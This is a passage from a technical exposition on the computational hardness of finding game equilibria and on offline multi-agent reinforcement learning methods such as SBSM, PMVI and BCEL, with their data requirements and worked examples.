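One piece of evidence is that an algorithm that only evaluates the circuits, without looking at how they work, needs exponentially many evaluations. Other evidence comes from cryptography. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that PPAD is as hard as two cryptographic problems, learning with errors and iterated squaring, and a 2026 proof based on the short integer solution problem. Learning with errors and short integer solutions underlie encryption and signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers, so a fast equilibrium algorithm would give new attacks on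 those problems.

The two-player result still held in November 2026, when *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) cited it as background. Recent satisfiability algorithms affect a stronger assumption, which matters only when the target gap is a fixed constant.

### From computing to learning

A simple reduction carries the hardness over to learning from data. Suppose an offline learner for general-sum games needs a number of records polynomial in the number of actions n, the unilateral coefficient C* and 1/ε, and runs in polynomial time. It could then solve a game whose payoffs are already known:

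1. Treat the n × n payoff tables as a Markov game with one state and one step.
2. Write down records of every joint action, each equally often, copying the rewards from the tables.
3. Run the learner on these records with ε = 1/n.

In the second step, each joint action makes up 1/n² of the data and no deviation plays it with probability above 1, so C* is at most n² and the learner needs only polynomially many records. A polynomial-time learner would therefore solve a PPAD-complete problem in polynomial time, so no such learner exists unless PPAD = P.

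The made-up dataset meets the usual assumptions. Cui and Du require the records to be independent and the rewards and next states to follow the game's rules, but the actions need not be random. If a method needs random actions, we can draw them at random, but the conclusion then assumes that no fast randomised algorithm solves every problem in PPAD. Anyone with the tables can calculate the gap of the learner's output and rerun the learner if the gap is too large.

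For the two sellers, C* is at most 10,000. If a learner needed (A + B) · C*/ε² records, where A and B are the numbers of actions, a target gap of 0.1 would take 200 million records, which a laptop could generate in minutes. More data cannot remove the computational obstacle, because even unlimited data would only give the learner the payoff table that the sellers started with. With a fixed number of players, polynomially many samples are enough to estimate the whole game, but *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) gives computational lower bounds that hold even when the game is known. Those bounds concern a restricted kind of CCE, which a later section covers.

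The reduction also limits oracle-efficient methods. In a one-state game, least-squares regression over a table is averaging the records of each joint action, so a method that runs in polynomial time with a regression oracle would also run in polynomial time without one. An oracle that made a polynomial-time method possible would have to solve a problem about as hard as finding the equilibrium.

### What uniform data leave open

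The reduction uses data spread evenly over all joint actions, which gives no hint about where an equilibrium lies. Data concentrated around one equilibrium can help the learner find it. Suppose each seller uses ten prices in equilibrium, and the log contains only the 1,900 joint actions, out of 10,000, that unilateral coverage requires. The first seller's ten equilibrium prices appear with all 100 of the rival's prices, while every other price appears with only ten. The learner can therefore identify both sellers' equilibrium prices from the log and find their probabilities with a linear program.

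The reduction cannot easily produce a dataset concentrated around an equilibrium, because building one requires already knowing the equilibrium. It therefore does not settle whether such data make an equilibrium easier to compute in general. It does rule out a polynomial-time learner that works on every dataset with unilateral coverage, since uniform data also have that coverage.

### Settling for a constant gap

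The hardness described so far applies to target gaps that shrink as the game grows. A faster search is possible for a fixed ε, such as 0.25 of the payoff range. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta proved in *Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies* that every two-player game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player mixes evenly over a short list of actions, possibly with repeats.

Suppose each player in an exact equilibrium draws k actions at random from their own strategy, then chooses uniformly from those draws. Every drawn action was a best reply to the opponent's original strategy. By Hoeffding's inequality, if k is more than 2 ln(4n)/ε², there is a positive chance that replacing both strategies changes the expected payoff of every action by at most ε/2. In that case, the drawn actions earn at most ε/2 less than the original equilibrium payoff and any alternative earns at most ε/2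 more, so neither player can gain more than ε by switching.

With ε = 0.25, lists of 266 actions are enough for a game with 1,000 actions per player, and lists of 487 are enough for a million. An algorithm can check every pair of short lists until it finds one that works. This takes n^(O(log n/ε²)) steps, a quasi-polynomial running time, meaning that the exponent grows only as a power of log n. The search is still far from practical, because with 1,000 actions and ε = 0.25 there are about 10^560 pairs of lists, compared with about 10^600 pairs of supports.

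The search is nonetheless close to the best possible, assuming the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) for PPAD, which states that End-of-a-Line takes time 2^Ω̃(n). Here n is now the size of the circuits, and the tilde allows for logarithmic factors in the exponent. Under this assumption, Rubinstein proved that for some constant ε, finding an ε-approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with N actions per player takes time N^(log^(1−o(1)) N).

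A known reduction translates End-of-a-Line circuits of size n into a game with about N = 2^√n actions per player. This makes n about (log N)², so if solving the circuits takes time 2^n, solving the game takes about N^(log N). A polynomial-size translation is unlikely, because combined with the short-list search it would solve End-of-a-Line in quasi-polynomial time. So finding a Nash equilibrium to constant accuracy in a two-player game is probably not PPAD-hard, though a polynomial-time algorithm is also unlikely.

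Rubinstein's constant is small and unspecified, and polynomial-time algorithms exist for larger gaps. For two players, the best guaranteed gap fell from 0.3393 to 1/3, and *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, October 2026) lowered it to about 0.3095. At that gap, each player could still gain up to about 31% of the payoff range by switching strategies.

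The gap that known polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee grows with the number of players. The best is ½ for three players, and a standard extension of that result gives ¾ for five and 8/9 for ten. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this growth is unavoidable under ETH for PPAD. For every constant gap below 1, there is a fixed number of players at which achieving it takes quasi-polynomial time.

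The proof starts with a two-player game whose equilibria are hard to compute and builds a new game with many players from it. Each player submits a sequence of joint actions for the old game, and a filter marks down the weaker submissions in each of t rounds. A player earns 1 if their submission is never marked down, and 0 otherwise. The filter guarantees that the average payoff is low. But unless the submissions reveal an approximate equilibrium of the old game, any player could earn almost 1 by submitting the strongest joint action in every round. Any strategies with a gap noticeably below 1 must therefore reveal such an equilibrium.

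### The assumption after October 2026

ETH for PPAD is named after the original ETH, which held that 3SAT, a standard satisfiability problem, takes time 2^(εn) for some constant ε > 0, where n is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that refuted it, and Anthropic has also produced one. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), only slightly below exponential.

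The new algorithms also speed up End-of-a-Line, because a 3SAT formula of size proportional to the circuits can express the condition that a string is the end of a path. Any version of ETH for PPAD that requires 2^Ω(n) time is therefore false. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026), which extends Rubinstein's bound to discounted Markov games, states the assumption in this form. Rubinstein's version still stands, as Deng and colleagues point out, because it requires only 2^Ω̃(n) time, which already allows for savings of this size.

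His conclusion would also hold after a larger speed-up, as long as End-of-a-Line cannot be solved in time 2^(n^(1−δ)) for any δ > 0, because the o(1) in his exponent absorbs the difference. Brunner and colleagues also recommend a weaker assumption for satisfiability, a hypothesis from 1990, and show that many lower bounds based on ETH still hold under it, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent.

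Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015) conjectured in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* that in some games with many players it is PPAD-complete to find strategies that leave almost every player with almost nothing to gain by switching. Deng and colleagues report that OpenAI, also in 2026, announced a proof in which the translation barely increases the size of the problem. Combined with ETH for PPAD, the conjecture gives a second argument that the short-list search is close to optimal.

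### Running time and queries

These hardness results apply to algorithms that can see every payoff. A query lower bound instead counts how many payoffs an algorithm must look up, with no limit on its computation time.

In a two-player game with n actions each, n² queries reveal the whole game, so the number of queries is not the obstacle. With m players and two actions each, the table has 2^m joint actions, or about a billion for 30 players, and an algorithm would need to find an equilibrium after reading only a small part of it. *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2013) proved that this is impossible for a strict notion of approximation, in which every action a player uses must be nearly optimal. Rubinstein extended the result to ordinary approximate equilibria, showing that for some constant approximation error, any algorithm needs 2^Ω(m) queries, even if it randomises and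 a small fraction of the players may be far from a best reply.

These bounds do not depend on PPAD ≠ P or any other unproven assumption. They are exponential in the number of players but not in the size of the table, so they do not prevent an algorithm from learning a two-player game. By contrast, Rubinstein describes an algorithm by Goldberg and Roth for many-player games with a compact description that makes only polynomially many queries but takes exponential time.

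The query bounds are also consistent with the polynomial sample bounds in the next section, because a dataset that covers an equilibrium and its deviations gives the learner information it would otherwise have to search for.

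## How much data is enough for many players if computing time is unlimited?

A learner with unlimited computing time could use the dataset to score every joint policy and keep the best. In the paper that introduced SBMM, Cui and Du present a method called SBSM (strategy-wise bonus with surrogate minimisation), whose scoring rule makes this work for any number of players and any payoffs. The amount of data it needs grows with the sum of the players' action counts instead of their product, but the search takes too long in all but the smallest games.

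### Scoring one policy

The ideal score for a candidate joint policy π would be its equilibrium gap, but the learner can't calculate that without knowing the game. SBSM instead uses an upper bound on the gap, which it calculates from the log as follows.

1. **Underestimate what each player earns.** Work backwards from the last step. At each state, average the estimated reward and next-state value over the joint actions that π plays, then subtract a strategy-wise bonus. Joint actions missing from the log count as 0.
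2. **Overestimate what each player could earn by deviating.** Hold the others to π and work backwards again for one player, this time adding the bonus. Joint actions missing from the log count as the maximum. At each state, take the player's best action.
3. **Add up the differences.** This gives surrogate(π) = Σ_i [ upper_i(π_−i) − lower_i(π) ], where upper_i and lower_i are the two estimates for player i.
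4. **Minimise.** Repeat for every candidate and output the one with the smallest surrogate.

Step 2 can ignore deviations that randomise, for the same reason that SBMM only has to check single-action replies.

The game with the mediator's coin shows how the scores work. Both players get 1 at (U, L), ½ at (D, R) and 0 otherwise, so (U, L) and (D, R) are both equilibria. Suppose the log has 100 records of every joint action except (U, L), which never appears. Suppose also that the recorded averages are exactly right and the bonus is 1/√n, or 0.1. The scores of the four policies that never randomise are:

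| Candidate | Row: upper − lower | Column: upper − lower | Surrogate | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (D, R) | 0.6 − 0.4 | 0.6 − 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (D, L) | 1 − 0 | 0.6 − 0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| (U, R) | 0.6 − 0 | 1 − 0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| (U, L) | 1 − 0 | 1 − 0 | 2 | 0 |

Of these four, (D, R) has the smallest surrogate, although both players would earn twice as much at (U, L). SBSM searches for a policy that can be shown from the data to be close to equilibrium, and a small gap does not measure how good the equilibrium is for the players.

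### Why an offline method needs optimism

Offline methods usually rely on pessimistic estimates, and Cui and Du believe that SBSM was the first to use optimism. The gap is the value of deviating minus the value of the policy, so an upper bound on it requires a high estimate of the first value and a low estimate of the second.

Suppose the log in the example also lacked (U, R). A pessimistic learner would value the row player's switch from D to U at 0, so (D, R) would look like an equilibrium even if the row player's true payoff at (U, R) were 1. The optimistic estimate raises the surrogate of (D, R) from 0.4 to 0.8, because the row player might gain by switching. Optimism here makes the learner avoid policies from which a player could deviate to poorly covered actions, whereas in online learning it encourages the learner to try such actions.

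PNVI, the earlier method for zero-sum games, also used a high estimate of the row player's payoffs, but there it served as a pessimistic estimate for the column player.

### Why the smallest surrogate has a small gap

With high probability, the upper and lower estimates are valid for every policy at once. Each term of the surrogate is then at least the corresponding term of the gap, so the surrogate is at least the gap. Let π̂ be SBSM's output and π* an equilibrium whose one-player deviations the log covers. Then

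Gap(π̂) ≤ surrogate(π̂) ≤ surrogate(π*) ≤ the expected bonuses under π* and its one-player deviations

up to constant factors in the last step. The middle inequality holds because π̂ minimises the surrogate. The last one holds because the gap of π* is 0, so only estimation error remains. None of the bonuses involve joint actions that need two players to deviate at once, which is why unilateral coverage is enough for general payoffs too.

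The surrogate also serves as a certificate because, unlike C*, it can be calculated from the log. Here it guarantees that (D, R) has a gap of at most 0.4. If a search stops early at a policy whose surrogate is 0.05 above the minimum, the guaranteed bound on the gap is only 0.05 larger.

*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies the surrogate to data that contain preferences instead of rewards, using both an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each reward.

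### How much data it takes

For m players with A_1, …, A_m actions, SBSM brings the gap below ε with a number of recorded episodes of order

m² · S² · (A_1 + … + A_m) · C* · H⁴ / ε²

up to logarithmic factors. The factor m² needs some care. Cui and Du's theorem has an explicit m in its bound on the gap, which becomes m² in the number of episodes. The corollary they draw from it leaves the m out, and they describe the sample complexity as linear in the number of players. Cui (2025), in *Learning in Structured Multi-agent Systems with Provable Guarantees*, repeats both statements. For 20 players the difference is a factor of 400.

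The factor m appears because the gap sums the gains of m players, and each contributes its own estimation error. If only the largest single gain matters, the learner can minimise the largest difference instead of the sum. *Offline Learning of Nash Stable Coalition Structures with Possibly Overlapping Coalitions* (2026) does this for games in which agents choose which groups to join. The same change to SBSM removes the factor m from the bound, although the total gain across all players can still be m times the largest one.

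The logarithmic factors add slightly to the dependence on the number of players, m. One of them contains the logarithm of the number of joint actions, and that logarithm grows in proportion to m. The total is still polynomial in m, whereas the number of joint actions is exponential in m.

The table compares the bounds for ten states, ten steps and ten actions per player, with equal coverage coefficients. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors but keeps m².

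| Method | Players | Episodes for a gap of ε | Multiple of the single-agent bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-LCB | One | S·C*·H³/ε² | 1 |
| SBMM | Two, zero-sum | S·(A + B)·C*·H⁴/ε² | 200 |
| SBSM | Two, any payoffs | m²·S²·(A + B)·C*·H⁴/ε² | 8,000 |
| SBSM | Twenty, any payoffs | m²·S²·ΣA_i·C*·H⁴/ε² | 8 million |

Eight million is a large multiple, but with 20 players and ten actions each there are 10^20 joint actions at every state.

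SBSM's bound has an extra factor of S compared with SBMM's. When SBMM reaches step h, it has one table of next-state values, built from the records of later steps. The errors in the step-h records are independent of that table, so an ordinary error bar works. SBSM has a different table for every candidate policy, and its error bars must hold for all of them. The proof uses a fine grid to cover all possible tables of S values, and the extra factor comes from the logarithm of the number of grid points, which is proportional to S.

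Nobody has shown that the extra factor is necessary. Two-player zero-sum games are a special case of general-sum games, so the lower bound of Yan and colleagues still applies, and dependence on the sum A + B is unavoidable for two players. Cui lists the optimal rate as an open problem.

### Twenty players, one state

The coverage coefficient can matter far more than the other factors. For example, a game with one state, one step and 20 players with two actions each has 2^20, or 1,048,576, joint actions. If the game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises, that equilibrium and its one-player deviations account for 21 of them.

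If the log is spread evenly over all the joint actions, the equilibrium makes up one record in 2^20, so C* is about a million. If the log is spread evenly over just the equilibrium and the 20 joint actions in which one player deviates from it, C* is 21, and the bound on the data needed is about 50,000 times smaller.

The learner needs to estimate 420 average payoffs, one for each of the 20 players at each of the 21 joint actions. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality just under 2,000 records of each joint action are enough to estimate them all to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. That requires about 41,000 records in total from the concentrated log and about 2 billion from the uniform one.

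The count of 21 assumes that no player randomises. If k of the 20 players mix over both actions, the equilibrium and its deviations reach 2^k · (21 − k) joint actions. That is 144 for three mixing players, 11,264 for ten and the full 1,048,576 for all 20. SBSM assumes the worst case for any joint action missing from the log, so its guarantee requires all of these joint actions to appear there.

When many players randomise, the number of records required can still grow exponentially with the number of players, even if C* is small. For example, C* is only 2 when all 20 players mix evenly and the log is uniform. But the version of Cui and Du's theorem that uses C* also requires a minimum number of records, of order 1/p, where p is the smallest probability that the behaviour policy gives to any joint action it plays. With the theorem's constants and 95% confidence, this minimum is about 2,800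 records for the log concentrated on 21 joint actions and 141 million for the uniform log.

### Why the query lower bound still holds

SBSM's polynomial data requirement doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound on payoff queries because, as Cui and Du explain, a dataset with good coverage contains information about the equilibrium.

This information is easy to see in the concentrated log, whose 21 recorded joint actions are one central joint action and 20 others that each differ from it in one player's choice. A learner who knew the log had been built this way could identify the equilibrium without looking at any payoffs. An algorithm that makes queries starts without that hint and has to find the equilibrium among a million joint actions. If it queries joint actions at random, it gets the uniform log, for which SBSM's guarantee also needs exponentially many records.

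The lower bound also implies that a procedure starting with no knowledge of the game cannot always use polynomially many plays to produce a log on which SBSM's guarantee applies. If it could, running SBSM on that log would find an equilibrium with polynomially many queries, which the lower bound rules out. In the worst case, then, a small log with good coverage has to come from players who were already near an equilibrium, or from someone who already knew which actions to sample.

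The 20-player game only illustrates coverage, because the lower bound is about much larger games. For m players with two actions each, *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* proves a bound with exponent m/22,170, so the bound passes a million queries only at about 443,000 players. The paper notes that its constants are poor.

### The cost of the search

SBSM scores a single policy quickly. In a game with three players, five actions each, ten states and five steps, one backward pass covers 62,500 combinations of step, state, joint action and next state. SBSM uses two passes per player, so a score takes about 375,000 basic operations, well under a millisecond on an ordinary computer. Adding players need not slow this down much, because joint actions that never appear in the log affect the score only through their total probability.

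There are too many joint policies to search them all. Each player chooses one of five actions in each of 50 situations, one for each combination of state and step. Three players make 150 choices, so there are 5^150 deterministic joint policies, or about 7 × 10^104. A machine that scored 10^18 policies a second would need about 10^79 years. An equilibrium may also require players to randomise. If the probabilities could take any multiple of 0.1, each player would have 1,001 possible mixes in each situation, and the search would cover about 10^450 joint policies.

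Zero-sum games avoid this search because the two players' payoffs cancel. The surrogate then splits into a part that depends only on the row player's strategy and a part that depends only on the column player's, and SBMM can minimise each separately. With general payoffs, changing one player's strategy changes every player's payoff and best deviation, so the learner has to choose all the strategies together.

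Working backwards one step at a time doesn't solve this either. Suppose the log covers two equilibria of the last state but covers the matching first-step play for only one of them. A learner that solves the last state first can pick the other equilibrium and then find no well-covered policy for the first step. SBSM avoids this by comparing complete policies.

A better search algorithm could run faster on some datasets, but PPAD-hardness makes it unlikely that any algorithm is fast on all of them. Cui and Du present SBSM's worst-case enumeration as consistent with that hardness. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* accordingly lists their approach as relying on an optimisation oracle.

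### Restricting the policies

Like SBMM, SBSM can work with a smaller, user-supplied class of policies. This restriction affects the data requirement and the computing time very differently. In the data bound, the covering term replaces the sum of action counts. This term is about 560 in the three-player game with a million recorded episodes if any policy is allowed.

| Policies allowed | Covering term | Policies to score |
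|---|---|---|
| All, including randomised ones | about 560 | infinitely many |
| All that never randomise | about 9 | 7 × 10^104 |
| A list of 1,000, which may randomise | at most 25 | 1,000 |

Considering only deterministic policies cuts the data requirement by a factor of about 60, but the search is still infeasible. The covering term is small because the error bars apply to one state at a time, so it depends on the 125 deterministic joint actions in each state and not on the number of complete policies.

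The whole search takes under a second with the list of 1,000 policies. The covering term is at most the number of players times the logarithm of the list's length, plus a small term for the states and steps, so doubling the list adds about 2 to this bound and doubles the running time. A list of 10^30 policies would raise the bound only to about 211, less than half the value for the unrestricted class, but no computer could search it.

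A finite list of policies should also make the extra factor of S unnecessary, though Cui and Du's bound keeps it. There are only as many tables of next-state values as policies on the list, so the proof could cover just those tables instead of every possible one.

As with SBMM, a short list may not contain anything close to an equilibrium. But Step 2 considers every action available to a deviating player, so a policy can't have a small gap just because the list leaves out the strategies that would beat it.

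Structured classes, such as the policies that a neural network can represent, fall between a short list and the full class. They are too large to enumerate, but their structure might make the surrogate easier to minimise. Cui and Du leave whether it does to future work.

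## What changes when there are too many states to list?

The amount of data that PNVI and SBSM need grows with the number of states, so neither is practical when the states are board positions or camera images. A single agent can handle this with function approximation, and so can players in a game. But the values they must represent are more complicated, because each depends on every player's action and on how every player will behave later. In two-player zero-sum games with suitable linear features, learning is still fast. For richer function classes, the sample-efficiency guarantees still hold, but the known method has to search over policies.

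### Linear Markov games

The simplest model is the linear Markov game, which *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) studied for two players. Each state and joint action has a list φ(s, a, b) of d known features. Rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in them:

r_h(s, a, b) = φ(s, a, b) · θ_h

P_h(s′ | s, a, b) = φ(s, a, b) · μ_h(s′)

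The learner knows φ but not θ_h or μ_h. Under this assumption, the value of a joint action is linear in the features for any policies the players follow afterwards, so d numbers per step determine it. The tabular setting is the special case with one feature for each combination of state and joint action, so d = S·A·B.

Features can let a learner infer the payoffs of some joint actions from records of others. In the earlier log that made learning impossible, (a₁, b₁) had a payoff of 0.25, (a₁, b₂) had 0.5, (a₂, b₂) had 0.75, and (a₂, b₁) never appeared. If the learner knows that every payoff is the sum of an effect of the row player's action and an effect of the column player's, the missing payoff must be 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.5. This assumption rules out both of the earlier games, which had payoffs of 0 and 1 for (a₂, b₁). The row player now always gains 0.25 more with a₂ than with a₁, and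 the column player always loses 0.25 less with b₁ than with b₂. The equilibrium is therefore (a₂, b₁), the one joint action missing from the log.

### PMVI

Pessimistic minimax value iteration (PMVI), the method of Zhong and colleagues, replaces the counting in PNVI with regression. It works backwards from the last step and does the following at each step h.

1. **Fit the values.** In each of the K recorded episodes, add the reward at step h to the low estimate of the next state's value. Ridge regression then finds the weights w that minimise the squared errors on these targets plus the squared length of w. Repeat with the high estimates.
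2. **Compute the bonus.** Set Γ(s, a, b) = β · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the records at this step.
3. **Build two matrices.** Subtract Γ from the low fit and add it to the high fit, then clip both to the possible range of values.
4. **Solve both games.** Keep the row player's strategy from the low matrix and the column player's from the high one. The values of the two games become the low and high estimates for step h − 1.

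The bonus is small if the log contains many records whose features point in the same direction as φ. With table features, it reduces to β/√(n + 1) for a joint action with n records, much like PNVI's bonus. In the additive example, suppose the log has n records of each of the three logged joint actions, with n large. Each logged joint action then has a bonus of about β/√n, and the missing one has a bonus of about β·√(3/n). The missing payoff is about 1.7 times as uncertain because its estimate combines three averages.

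Each matrix game in step 4 is zero-sum, so a linear program solves it. Learners that explore use optimistic estimates for both players, which means a high estimate of the payoff for the row player, who maximizes it, and a low estimate for the column player, who minimizes it. Because the two estimates differ, the game becomes general-sum, and its Nash equilibrium is hard to compute. The online algorithm in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* therefore computes a coarse correlated equilibrium at each state instead.

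PMVI solves games only at states in the log, so 10,000 episodes of ten steps require at most 200,000 small linear programs, however many states exist. During play, each player also solves one linear program at every state they reach. Each game's payoff matrix still has A·B entries, so the running time depends on the number of actions even though the data bound doesn't.

### Relative uncertainty

Zhong and colleagues express coverage in terms of the same square root that appears in the bonus. For an equilibrium (μ*, ν*), the relative uncertainty is

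RU = max { max over ν of Σ_h E[√(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)] under (μ*, ν), max over μ of Σ_h E[√(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)] under (μ, ν*) }

and if there are several equilibria, the smallest RU counts. This is unilateral coverage for directions in feature space. In a one-step table game whose equilibrium doesn't randomise, RU is 1/√(1 + n*), where n* is the number of records of the rarest joint action among the equilibrium and its one-player deviations. Irrelevant records can't make it worse, because Λ counts records and not shares. The log also need not come from a fixed policy. Players may learn as they go, or an adversary may choose the actions, provided that the rewards and next states follow the rules of the game.

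PMVI's gap is at most 4β · RU, where β is of order d·H. The proof is the one for PNVI, with the sum of bonuses along one-player deviations at the end. If the log gives those deviations a constant share of the records, the gap falls below ε after a number of episodes of order

d³ · H⁴ / ε²

up to logarithmic factors, with no mention of states or actions. That is a lot of data. In the game with ten states, ten steps and two actions per player, table features give d = 40, and the formula comes to 640 million episodes for a target gap of 1. PNVI's better version needs about 16,000 times fewer for the same coverage. Cui and Du note that PMVI isn't optimal when the data cover everything or when the players take turns.

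To prove the matching lower bound, Zhong and colleagues construct, for any algorithm, a linear game and a dataset on which the ratio of the gap to the relative uncertainty (RU) is at least a constant on average. No method can therefore guarantee a gap smaller than a constant times RU across all linear games, and PMVI is within a factor of β of that limit. With 40 features and ten steps, β is about 400, which translates into a factor of 160,000 in data. As with unilateral coverage, the lower bound is a worst-case result.

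### Closing most of the gap

Part of the excess comes from reusing data. The regression targets at step h contain value estimates that PMVI fitted to later steps of the same episodes, so the error bars have to hold for every value function it might have fitted. This multiplies the error by √d. The same problem gave SBSM its extra factor of S.

Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, split the estimated value of the next state into the true equilibrium value and a remainder. The true value is a fixed function, so an ordinary error bar is enough for it. The remainder still needs the stronger kind of error bar, but it is small once there is enough data. In the single-agent case this lowers β from order d·H to order √d·H, which cuts the data requirement by a factor of d, or 40 in the example. Weighting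 the records by their estimated variance also improves the dependence on H. They extend the technique to two-player zero-sum games and prove a tighter lower bound. Their algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors and still runs in polynomial time.

The tighter bound requires a stronger condition on the data. The single-agent theorem assumes that the log covers every direction in feature space, meaning that κ, the smallest eigenvalue of the average φφᵀ, is above zero, and that it contains more than about d²H²/κ episodes. Because features have length at most 1, κ can't exceed 1/d, so the theorem needs at least about d³H² episodes, or 6.4 million for 40 features and ten steps. PMVI's bound is looser but holds for data concentrated around one equilibrium, which is probably more useful if the logs come from competent players.

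Both methods need rewards and transitions to be linear. Zhong and colleagues point out that assuming only linear value functions is weaker, and that online learners can still find equilibria from a reasonable amount of data under that assumption. They kept the stronger assumption because they think fast computation probably requires it.

### BCEL

PMVI's bonus, like PEVI's, doesn't extend to neural networks. Bellman-consistent pessimism avoids this problem by working with whole functions, and Zhang and colleagues extend it to games with any number of players and any payoffs. In their method, BCEL (Bellman-consistent equilibrium learning), the user supplies a class Π of joint policies and, for each player i, a class F_i of functions f(s, a) that estimate player i's total future reward from state s and joint action a.

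1. **Build the version spaces.** For each player and each policy, keep the functions in F_i whose Bellman error on the log is below a threshold. "Each policy" includes every candidate in Π and every policy that results when that player alone deviates from a candidate.
2. **Read off optimistic and pessimistic values.** The highest value that any surviving function gives to a policy at the starting state is an upper bound on its true value, and the lowest is a lower bound.
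3. **Estimate the gap.** For each candidate, take the highest upper bound among a player's deviations and subtract the lower bound on what that player earns under the candidate. The estimated gap is the largest such difference over players.
4. **Minimise.** Output the candidate with the smallest estimated gap.

BCEL follows the same procedure as SBSM but gets its error bars from a different source. In a one-step game with a full table of functions, the lower bound for a policy π is its average recorded payoff minus √(β_f · Σ π(a)²/p(a)), where p(a) is the share of records that show joint action a and β_f is the threshold from step 1. Apart from clipping, the subtracted term is SBSM's strategy-wise bonus. With more steps the methods differ, since SBSM applies its bonus at every state and BCEL takes the extreme value only at the start.

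The same four steps find three kinds of equilibrium. For a Nash equilibrium, the candidates are independent policies, and a player deviates by switching to another policy of their own. For a CCE, the candidates may also be coordinated, but the deviations are the same. A correlated equilibrium is stricter than a CCE because a player hears the mediator's recommendation before deciding whether to follow it. A deviation is then a rule that assigns an action to each recommendation, such as "play D whenever told U". With two actions at a single state, a player has four such rules, compared with two ways to ignore the mediator.

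### What BCEL assumes and guarantees

Like Bellman-consistent pessimism, BCEL needs realizability and completeness, but it needs them for more policies, namely every candidate and every deviation by player i. Zhang and colleagues allow both conditions to hold approximately, but the guarantee then includes an extra error that more data won't remove.

The additional policies require little extra data. Suppose the user lists 1,000 joint policies for three players. Each player can combine any of their own 1,000 policies with any candidate for the others, which gives up to 3 million deviations. The data bound depends on the natural logarithm of the number of policies, which rises from about 7 to about 15. But the number of version spaces to build grows about 3,000-fold.

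With rewards of up to 1 per step and exact assumptions, the number of records needed for a gap of ε is of order

C · log(|F| · |Π_ext|) / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

where Π_ext is the class of candidates and deviations. The coefficient C measures how well the data cover all one-player deviations from an equilibrium in Π. As in the single-agent case, it compares Bellman errors and not visits. The formula is otherwise the one for a single agent.

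Zhang and colleagues count only deviations within the policy class, so bounding the true gap also requires assuming that each player's class nearly contains a best response.

Like C*, C depends on an equilibrium that nobody knows yet. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) calls such conditions ill-posed in general-sum games, which can have several equilibria. A user can still calculate BCEL's estimated gap from the log, as they can SBSM's surrogate, but the estimate is only as trustworthy as the assumptions about F, which the user can't fully check from the data.

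### When the data can skip some deviations

Cui and Du showed that learning can fail if the data miss one deviation. Zhang and colleagues show that many deviations need much less data than unilateral coverage suggests. For any policy π in the class, BCEL's output π̂ satisfies, with high probability,

Gap(π̂) ≤ Gap(π) + max over players of min over deviations π̃ of [ width(π̃) + width(π) + shortfall(π̃) ]

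apart from approximation error. The width of a policy is the difference between its upper and lower bounds. The shortfall of π̃ is how far its upper bound is below that of the player's most promising deviation. The older guarantee has a maximum over deviations where this one has a minimum. BCEL doesn't have to know which π̃ gives the smallest bound.

Their example is a one-step zero-sum game. The row player wants a high payoff and the column player wants a low one. (The paper's text assigns these roles the other way round, but then (a₁, b₁) would not be an equilibrium.)

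| Payoff (share of the log) | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.5 (90%) | 0.75 (1%) | 0.75 (1%) |
| a₂ | 0.25 (1%) | 0 (1.5%) | 0 (1.5%) |
| a₃ | 0.25 (1%) | 0 (1.5%) | 0 (1.5%) |

The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁), since either player would lose 0.25 by switching. Each of the four deviations has 1% of the records, so the unilateral coefficient is 100. For a target gap of 0.05, the standard bound gives 100/0.05² = 40,000 records, up to constants and logarithms.

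But we only need to know that a bad deviation is bad, which takes fewer records than learning its payoff to within 0.05. Once the log has on the order of 1/0.01 = 100 records, the upper bounds on all four deviations are, with high probability, below the upper bound on staying put. The most promising "deviation" is then (a₁, b₁) itself, which has 90% of the records and a shortfall of zero. Learning its payoff to within 0.05 takes 1/(0.9 × 0.05²), or about 444 records. The requirement is the larger of the two numbers, 444, which is one-ninetieth of the earlier requirement.

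The constants matter here. Ruling out a deviation that lowers a player's payoff by 0.25 takes error bars of about that width, so it needs around 16 records of each deviation and 1,600 in total. At a target of 0.05, a factor of 25 is therefore a more realistic estimate of the reduction in records. At a target of 0.01, the requirement falls from 1 million records to about 11,000, which is the full factor of 90. If the deviations lowered the payoff by only 0.05, the reduction at a target of 0.05 would be small.

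The bound also explains an earlier case in which a₁ always gave the maximum payoff of 1 and a₂ never appeared in the log. The upper bound on a₂ is 1, but a₁ has the same upper bound and many records, so its shortfall is zero and its width is small. The guarantee is therefore good even though the unilateral coefficient is infinite. In the pair of games that Cui and Du used for their impossibility result, by contrast, the missing payoff could be 1, while the row player's well-recorded alternative gives 0.25. The shortfall is 0.75 and the bound is useless, as the impossibility result implies it must be.

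Most of the improvement comes from the analysis and not the algorithm, so in one-step games SBSM would benefit from the same argument.

### Avoiding the table of joint actions

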